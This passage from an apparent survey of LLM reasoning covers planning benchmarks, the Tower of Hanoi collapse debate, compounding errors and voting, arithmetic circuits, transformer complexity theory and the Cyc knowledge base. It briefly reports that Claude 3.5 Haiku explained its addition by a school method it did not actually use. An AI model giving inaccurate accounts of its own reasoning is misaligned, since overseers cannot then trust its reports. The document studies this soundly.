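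Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten tasks with no solution among their 50. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. Models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When they did not act step by step, more than half of their successes came from one task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. Reasoning models may do better, but in an earlier test that the paper cites, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of impossible Blocks World problems. A classical planner can determine whether a task is solvable by checking every reachable state, if there are few enough of them.

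Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found the same division in a different way. They gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026), a test that breaks planning into eight smaller skills. Two separate abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. One covers single steps (which actions are possible now, and what state follows). The other covers the whole space of states (which facts are reachable at all, and which must become true at some point in every plan). Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The models tested were small, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

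Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, and they say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind seem to report the opposite. They compared Gemini 3 Pro on large Blocks World problems with A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes. A* had 60 seconds per problem and solved none, while Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to collect and stack.

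The design of the problems explains much of this. In the main versions, no tower contains more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The best plan is then to dig out each of these blocks and stack them up. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, the shortest plan has length

∑ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

where the sum runs over all b in T. Removing a covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. In one problem with 50 blocks, b3 must end up on b16, with seven blocks on top of b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions. No search is necessary. Gemini found and used a recipe that suits these problems, whereas A* received no hint that such a recipe existed. That is a real ability, but different from solving hard optimal planning problems in general.

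Gemini solved about 58% of the problems with many goal blocks and found a shortest plan for only 21%, although the abstract describes the models as tracking the optimum with "near-perfect precision". When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that digging out one could affect the other, Gemini still solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

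A* can guarantee a shortest plan because it never overestimates how many actions remain. For each state, it adds this estimate to the number of actions taken so far, and it always continues from the state with the lowest total. Suppose it has reached the goal of the Sussman anomaly in six actions and every unexplored state has a total of at least six. Any plan through one of those states must take at least six actions, so no shorter plan exists. A language model that returns the same six actions gives no such proof. VAL would confirm that the plan works, but it would not show whether a shorter one exists.

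## Carrying out a known procedure: the Tower of Hanoi and long multiplication

Some problems can be solved without search by following a known procedure, so the only way to fail is to make a mistake in one of the steps. Language models make such mistakes, which ordinary computer programs almost never do. In June 2025, a study of these mistakes started a widely reported dispute about whether the models reason at all, much of it about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

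### A procedure with 2ⁿ − 1 moves

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes, stacked on A with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on top of a smaller one. A recursive procedure, meaning one that uses itself on smaller cases, solves it:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks from A to B by this same procedure.
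2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from B to C by this same procedure.

With one disk, only step 2 is left. With three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, the procedure takes seven moves, moving the disks in this order: 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg.

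A program of about ten lines carries this out for any number of disks. A language model writing out the moves has some chance of error at each one. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless run shrinks with length as it did in the Sokoban corridors:

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
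| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At 99.9% per move, the chance of finishing 15 disks is about 6 in a quadrillion.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can attempt before its chance of completing every step correctly falls to s. This number is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy per step. For a 50% chance, it is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Models with these three accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

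The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. The last assumption is too strict for Hanoi if any valid solution counts, since a model can make a legal but unnecessary move and still reach the goal. The other two also turned out to be wrong, in ways that matter for the dispute.

### Collapse at eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on progressively larger versions of four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution,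 however long. The study mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, even though most were far below their token limits. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning as problems get harder.

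A fixed error rate per move, compounded over longer solutions, does not explain the collapse in Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and it should have solved eight disks about two times in three, but it almost never did. A fixed rate would also put the first error at about the same move with ten disks and with twelve, but the error typically came around move 100 with ten and sometimes before move 50 with twelve.

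In the most surprising experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive Hanoi algorithm to the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size as before. They report the same for Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence because a model that followed the supplied algorithm faithfully would still have had to search. The algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes those that don't lead to a solution.

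### Objections and replies

The best-known objections come from Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short preprint comment dated 10 June 2025 with preliminary experiments. A. Lawsen is the only listed author. According to a note in the paper, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, did enough of the work to be first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it.

One objection is that the answers did not fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, that limit leaves room for 12 or perhaps 13 disks, so no model could have listed the moves for 15. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing outputs in which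 a model wrote that it would cut the list short. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, an error that cutting the list short would not explain.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the full answer is too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, in ten trials per setting, so the length of a single answer cannot be the whole explanation. Shorter requests do not stop errors from compounding, however, since one illegal move in any of them ruins the run. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks on. They mostly made legal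 moves but shuffled disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is decisive for the instances it covers. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had originally counted every attempt at it as a failure. They later dropped these cases, but point out that their models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have this problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it had little trouble with a boat for two, and that with a boat for four it reliably took 100 pairs across. Taking 100 pairs across is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. Gemini had most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with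 few solutions and no simple pattern.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Hanoi moves for 15 disks, rather than the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for good statistics. Writing the program shows knowledge of the procedure without requiring the model to carry it out. It is weaker evidence that the models worked out the procedure themselves, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues compare using a program to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to see the student's understanding. That is a fair reason to ban programs from the test, but it does not apply when the goal is to get the disks moved, and models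 now routinely run the code they write.

Other critics blamed the failures on sampling, because a model that draws its tokens at random will occasionally draw a bad one in a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token, and it did no better. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it sampled. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but compounding errors still could be, because the most probable token is sometimes wrong.

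### Accuracy that falls along the way

Sinha and colleagues tried to measure execution alone. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and the dictionary remained available throughout. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

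Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, which contradicts the fixed p in the formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When they made all of those answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still a little lower than at the start, though larger models closed most of that gap. The more wrong answers they planted instead, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were just as susceptible to it. Next-token training rewards plausible continuations of the text so far, and a text full of mistakes plausibly continues with more mistakes. So errors are not independent either, since one makes the next more likely.

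Qwen3's reasoning versions did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They may have learned from reinforcement learning to aim for a right answer instead of a typical one, or they may have worked out each turn afresh. Reasoning also made much longer runs possible within one answer. The researchers measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not get beyond about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Results varied this widely among models released within a few months of each other, so no single collapse point should be read as a limit of the technology.

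### A million moves, one at a time

In November 2025 a system built on a small language model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Each call produced one move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy for choosing the next move, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. The prompt left out the rest of the run, so the model could not be thrown off by a long text or a record of earlier mistakes.

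A move still needed more than 99.9% accuracy, so the system took votes. It kept calling the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a million flawless moves are virtually impossible without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a flawless run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the number of votes manageable. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

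This works only if the model's errors differ from one attempt to the next, because a mistake that it makes every time will win the vote. On 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never failed at the same step. In the full run, some steps were much harder than the rest for no visible reason, and one of them needed 18 rounds. It helped to discard overlong or badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them, because the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten when an answer ran past about 700 tokens. Majority voting does not work well on every task, since Sinha and colleagues had found that it barely helped on their running totals.

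The success also depended on the strategy in the prompt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had split up the same puzzle and failed at eight disks, using prompts adapted from the original ones, which state the rules but no method. In the million-move run, people chose the step size, and an ordinary program ran the loop, passed on the position and counted the votes, but did not check whether moves were legal. The neural network followed the rule, and the explicit structure around it made the result reliable. This is evidence that a designed symbolic frame can be enough to make an unreliable component exact, but not that such a frame is necessary.

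### Does a cliff show that the reasoning was fake?

Accuracy falls in the same way in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles including Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small instances and fell abruptly past a threshold that depended on the task, often by more than half. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers had proposed in advance that accuracy would decline gradually if models were genuinely reasoning algorithmically and collapse if they were matching patterns, so they concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

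That test cannot distinguish between the two, at least for Hanoi. In the table above, a model that follows the right procedure with 99.9% accuracy per move solves 77% of puzzles with eight disks but under 2% with twelve. The drop is steep because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, go further and show how a cliff can appear even when the horizontal axis is the number of moves. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. At each step of a long repetitive task the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore many similar ones. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly wrongly, that the small errors add up over the length of the text, and that the output stays correct until their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has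 two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to a simple expression for accuracy on a task of length c:

1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

A model with 95% accuracy on 100 moves would have 90% accuracy on 200 moves and 81% on 400 if its errors were independent. Under this formula, its accuracy would instead be 53% and 17%. As the number of moves grows, accuracy stays close to perfect at first and then drops quickly, even though the model's method has not changed.

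The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, whereas a model that assumed independent errors fitted them badly. For Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also supplied a rule that makes choosing the disk trivial. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's place in order of size, starting from the smallest. Move 6 is 110, so it moves the second-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve the formula predicted.

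A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove that attention noise is the cause, and all three models date from 2025. But the result does remove the main reason for interpreting a collapse as a failure of reasoning. Even if accumulated noise is the cause, the practical problem remains because the runs still fail. *LEAD (2026)* suggests that future tests ask for the position after every move as well as the move itself. An examiner could then distinguish a model that chose the wrong move from one that chose correctly but recorded the result wrongly.

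### What a network learns when it learns arithmetic

Long multiplication raises the question, left open by Hanoi, of whether the network has the procedure at all. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and almost none of two four-digit numbers. They also trained GPT-3 further on a large set of multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. They attributed this to transformers matching and combining fragments of calculations they have seen, without learning the general method. Writing out the working and reinforcement learning have since raised scores a great deal, but whether a model has learned the method or a collection of fragments is still the right question to ask.

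In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other works only on the last digits and contains what amounts to an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

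This is more than a memorised list of sums. The researchers found that the model used the same table entry in quite different texts, such as a list of references where it had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Reusable parts like this give some support to the structure claim, since nobody built them in. But together they do not make up the school algorithm. The trick works for two-digit numbers because a rough estimate leaves only one candidate answer. For two 20-digit numbers, estimating to within ten would mean working out nearly the whole answer. Because the model's explanation does not match its method, asking how it did a calculation is also a limited way to check its arithmetic.

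Raju and Netrapalli found indirect signs of the same patchwork. Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the numbers got longer. They suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one explicit method, with each number split into a list of digits and the word "addition" left out, its errors followed the curve the formula predicted.

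They disagree with *Faith and Fate* about multiplication. When they had models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, accuracy again followed the noise formula, which to them suggests slips in a working method and not a missing one. They also found a way to reduce the slips. The prompt told the model to turn each number into a polynomial, multiply the polynomials and turn the result back into a number. To multiply 23 by 47, for example, the model would write

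(2x + 3)(4x + 7) = 8x² + 26x + 21

and then set x to 10, which gives 800 + 260 + 21 = 1,081. The arithmetic is the same, but every digit now carries a label for its place, so attention is less likely to land on the wrong one. With this prompt the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain prompt. Better notation, which is about as symbolic as an intervention can be, did more than a bigger network.

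### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A different kind of argument holds that transformers cannot, in principle, carry out long procedures. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before producing the next token, however long the input is. Theorists make this limit precise using circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without first writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with the input length.

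Using written steps as scratch paper extends this class. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple computer with fixed memory, under a mild assumption about the transformer's design. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists generally believe that P is larger than TC0. If so, there are problems that transformers can solve only with written steps.

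These theorems do not explain some of the failures that people often cite them to explain. Multiplying two whole numbers and adding up a list of numbers are both in TC0, yet in the test by Sinha and colleagues, models that answered at once could not add more than about six numbers. The researchers also tested multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe lies outside TC0 when the chain can be arbitrarily long. Without written working, models failed with only two matrices, although a fixed number of layers can easily compute that product.

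The theorems cover all input lengths at once, so they rule out nothing for any particular length. The result about P shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also assumes that the network performs each step exactly, an assumption that fails in the Tower of Hanoi.

Writing out steps may also help a model stay exact. Inside the network, a small error in a vector passes on to the next layer. When the model writes a token, it chooses one item from a finite vocabulary, and Raju and Netrapalli point out that this choice rounds small errors away. They suggest that this rounding is why models are perfect on short tasks, and that a model reasoning in unrounded vectors, as some researchers have proposed, would lose this protection. A written token is a discrete symbol, just as "Andorra" is in a rule base, so the next step can start from it as if no error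 had occurred. If the error is too large to round away, the model writes the wrong token and the next step starts from that.

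## Hand-written common sense: Cyc

The planning and puzzle-solving tests came with written rules. Blocks World needs only four actions, and the rules of the Tower of Hanoi fit into two sentences. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for everyday life. A program that checks personnel records, for example, would need a rule that nobody starts a job before they are born. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

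The Cyc project was a response to two problems with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in one field. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described these systems as brittle, because they failed on problems that their builders had not foreseen. They also took a great deal of labour to build, because people had to work out what the specialists knew, express it in a formal language and type it in, a problem called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The Cyc team thought that a broad store of common sense would help with both problems, because a program could use general knowledge or an analogy when its specialised rules did not apply. They planned to build this store over the following decade.

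In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the knowledge his team put into the program. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books leave such things out because readers would find them confusing or insulting, so Lenat did not expect a program to learn them by reading. Reading also seemed to require them. Someone who reads "the box is in the pen" knows that the pen must be one for animals, because a box does not fit into a writing pen. Lenat's solution was to "prime the pump" with a million axioms written by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the program would know enough to learn more by itself.

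### Entering an axiom

Lenat and Marcus describe how the work went. Staff called ontologists looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Suppose somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know whose head it is, because horses have heads and barns don't. (Pronoun puzzles like this later became a test of common sense in their own right.)

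The ontologist then makes the statement as general as it can be while still usually true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Extending the second statement beyond physical parts would be a mistake, since different objects often share an owner or a price. A software tool helps the ontologist generalize by moving up Cyc's hierarchy of types, from "horse" towards "physical object".

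Another tool looks for assertions already in Cyc that seem to contradict the new one. Often both are right, but in different settings, so the ontologist puts each into its own context, or "microtheory". For example, Jedi exist in Cyc's Star Wars context but not in its real-world context. Contexts also save writing, because assertions in the context for 2023 don't each have to begin with the date. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Before an axiom goes in, a person checks that it is usually true, general enough and in the right context.

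The horse's head shows why this took so long. The ontologist also has to record that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse, and that the head faces forward and is about a tenth the size of the body. Almost all of these facts have exceptions, such as the occasional horse born with two heads.

A general rule can save Cyc's ontologists from writing millions of separate statements. By Lenat and Marcus's count, it would take about 100 million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, or 50 million if each pair counts once. Instead, the ontologists gave Cyc the biological classification and a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

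### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Call the parent p, the daughter d and the event e. The facts are:

- d is p's daughter.
- In e, d walks.
- p sees e.
- There is no earlier event in which d walked.

None of them mentions smiling, so the program needs rules to get from the facts to the question. Lenat and Marcus list six:

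1. People love their children.
2. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

In logic, rule 1 looks like this, where "∧" means "and":

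For every x and y: Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)

The program now adds the opposite of what it hopes to show, "p is not smiling during e", and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, and the facts and rules are true, then the added sentence must be false. Lenat and Marcus give the first two steps and leave out the rest, which could go like this:

1. Rules 6 and 1 together imply that people love their daughters.
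2. So p loves d.
3. Since d has never walked before, e is her first step, which rule 4 counts as a significant accomplishment.
4. Since p sees e, rule 5 implies that p knows d is walking.
5. By rule 2, p is happy.
6. By rule 3, p is smiling during e, which contradicts the added sentence.

The answer is therefore yes, and the same steps explain why.

There is a gap between steps 4 and 5. Rule 5 implies that the parent knows who is walking, but not that the parent knows it is the first time. A parent who wrongly believes the child walked at nursery yesterday has less reason to smile. An ontologist has to notice this gap, which readers fill without thinking. Lenat and Marcus present the six rules as part of a larger set, which would need one more rule to close the gap.

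### Arguments instead of proofs

The deduction is logically valid, but its rules are only usually true. Some people don't love their children, and some don't smile when they are happy. If each of the six rules held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74% of cases. A hundred independent rules that each held in 99% of cases would all hold in about 37%. The conclusion may still be true when a rule fails. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument, not a proof.

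This is default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until something counts against it. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can remove an old conclusion. If Cyc learns that a dentist has just numbed the parent's face, it has to make an exception to rule 3 and withdraw the conclusion about the smile. Strict soundness does little to prevent false conclusions here, because "people love their children" is false if taken literally.

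At first Cyc attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. Lenat explains that the team gave this up because nobody knew the real probabilities, and the system would have become unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Builders of expert systems already routinely adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would override another. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to choose between them.

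One such rule is to prefer the more specific argument. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home and that most people in Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc finds an argument for each language and chooses Basque, because that argument is about Fred's city rather than the whole country. Lenat and Marcus present this as a hypothetical case, and most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish. Given the false premise about Vitoria, Cyc would reach the wrong conclusion about Fred's language, even though it would explain its reasoning clearly.

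### A language too expressive for its theorem prover

Many symbolic systems store knowledge in simple forms such as knowledge graphs, which link pairs of things: Andorra, is a, country. Programs can search these quickly, but much of what people say does not fit into them. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike, yet all Swedes have the same king and most have different mothers. Logic marks the difference by the order of its quantifiers:

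- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

People also talk about what others believe or want. One of Lenat's examples is "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". Cyc began with a simpler notation, but by the late 1980s its builders had moved to CycL, a language based on higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements.

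Such a language makes reasoning much harder. Unlike first-order logic, full higher-order logic under its standard interpretation has no mechanical proof method that is both sound and complete. Lenat says the team gave up completeness to gain expressiveness and efficiency.

Cyc's developers also separated its knowledge from its reasoning methods. CycL holds a clean version of every assertion, and Cyc also keeps copies in other formats for special-purpose programs, each of which handles one kind of problem fast. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One deals with relations that chain together, like being located in something. A general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on, to find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The special reasoner works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Others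 solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

When Cyc receives a question, the fastest reasoner that can make progress takes a step, and this repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time. If Cyc is too slow at some task, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to people who do the task quickly and asks how they avoid all those steps. Their answers often lead to another reasoner. Cycorp, the company that Lenat founded to develop Cyc, says that the system can produce arguments hundreds or thousands of steps long in real time.

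The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. About ten years before the paper, the team had quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This is a problem for the idea that once people have written down enough knowledge, one general method of reasoning is enough to use it. It does not show that general theorem provers are useless, because Cyc's prover received only questions that more than a thousand other programs had failed to answer, and it had to search among tens of millions of assertions in an unusually expressive language. Classical planners also use a general search method and do well, but their domain files contain only a few kinds of action. In Cyc, people had to write reasoning shortcuts as well as facts.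 This also makes Cyc's answers a little harder to vouch for, since they depend on the code of many separate reasoners rather than a few logical rules that anyone can check.

### What forty years produced

By 2023 the work had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu's essay written as an obituary for the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. That comes to about seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule, which is not much, but nobody knew how many rules would be enough. Cycorp also found that larger teams usually got less done in total, so hiring more people did not help much.

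Liu concludes that Cyc has failed and still shows no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat's own statements support much of this. The plan in 1984 was to write a million axioms, after which Cyc would start to learn by reading. By 1995 it had about a million, and Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2016 he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. Yet in 2023, with tens of millions of assertions, Cyc had still not started learning by reading as planned, and people were checking each new assertion by hand.

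Cyc found paying customers. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes the best-documented case, a system for heart researchers at the Cleveland Clinic. A researcher types a long question in English, and Cyc turns the parts it can interpret into fragments of logic. Surprisingly often, medical knowledge and common sense leave only one way to fit the fragments together. Cyc then queries the hospital's databases and combines the results. The clinic reran one set of 275 queries every quarter to produce figures for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. Building the system enlarged Cyc by only about 2%, which suggests that much of its general knowledge was reusable.

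In another project with the clinic, statistical analysis had linked mutations to diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, from a mutation through a protein to, say, early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look up. MIT Technology Review reports that Cyc also flagged a possible case of insider trading, using an organisational chart that showed two people had once sat next to each other. Cycorp now markets Cyc to hospitals for tasks such as assigning billing codes and disputing refused insurance claims.

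These uses are real, but they are what a good expert system does, and most of the accounts come from Cycorp or its partners. We cannot easily tell whether a simpler database program would have done as well. Davis and Marcus (2015) complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that AI researchers generally regarded it as "a very elaborate failure". Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, had known Lenat since the early 1980s and asked several times to try Cyc, but he says in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he never got access.

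The failure to learn by reading is strong evidence against Lenat's plan, but weaker evidence against the value of written knowledge in general. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) take up the old goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* and cite Cyc as the precedent. Two of them had worked on the Cleveland Clinic system.

### Common sense without axioms

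Language models got past the bottleneck in the way Lenat had ruled out, by learning from text without an initial store of axioms. They also picked up much of what the text leaves unsaid. Wolfram suspects that an LLM could now generate many of the statements that people typed into Cyc. He concludes that common sense does not fundamentally need structured logic, though he adds that the LLM may be far less efficient and perhaps less reliable. This is strong evidence against the design claim for everyday knowledge, because engineers did not have to write the axioms.

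However, Cyc keeps each fact as a separate assertion, with a record of where it came from, so someone who doubts an answer can follow the steps back to the assertion and correct it. An LLM's knowledge is spread across its weights, with no entry to look up and no record of sources. Cycorp (2021) claimed that machine learning can never explain its reasoning step by step and that Cyc always can. The claim about machine learning is outdated, because reasoning models now write out their steps. But those may not be the steps that produced the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition showed.

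### Why models make facts up

The most serious weakness of an LLM as a store of knowledge is hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

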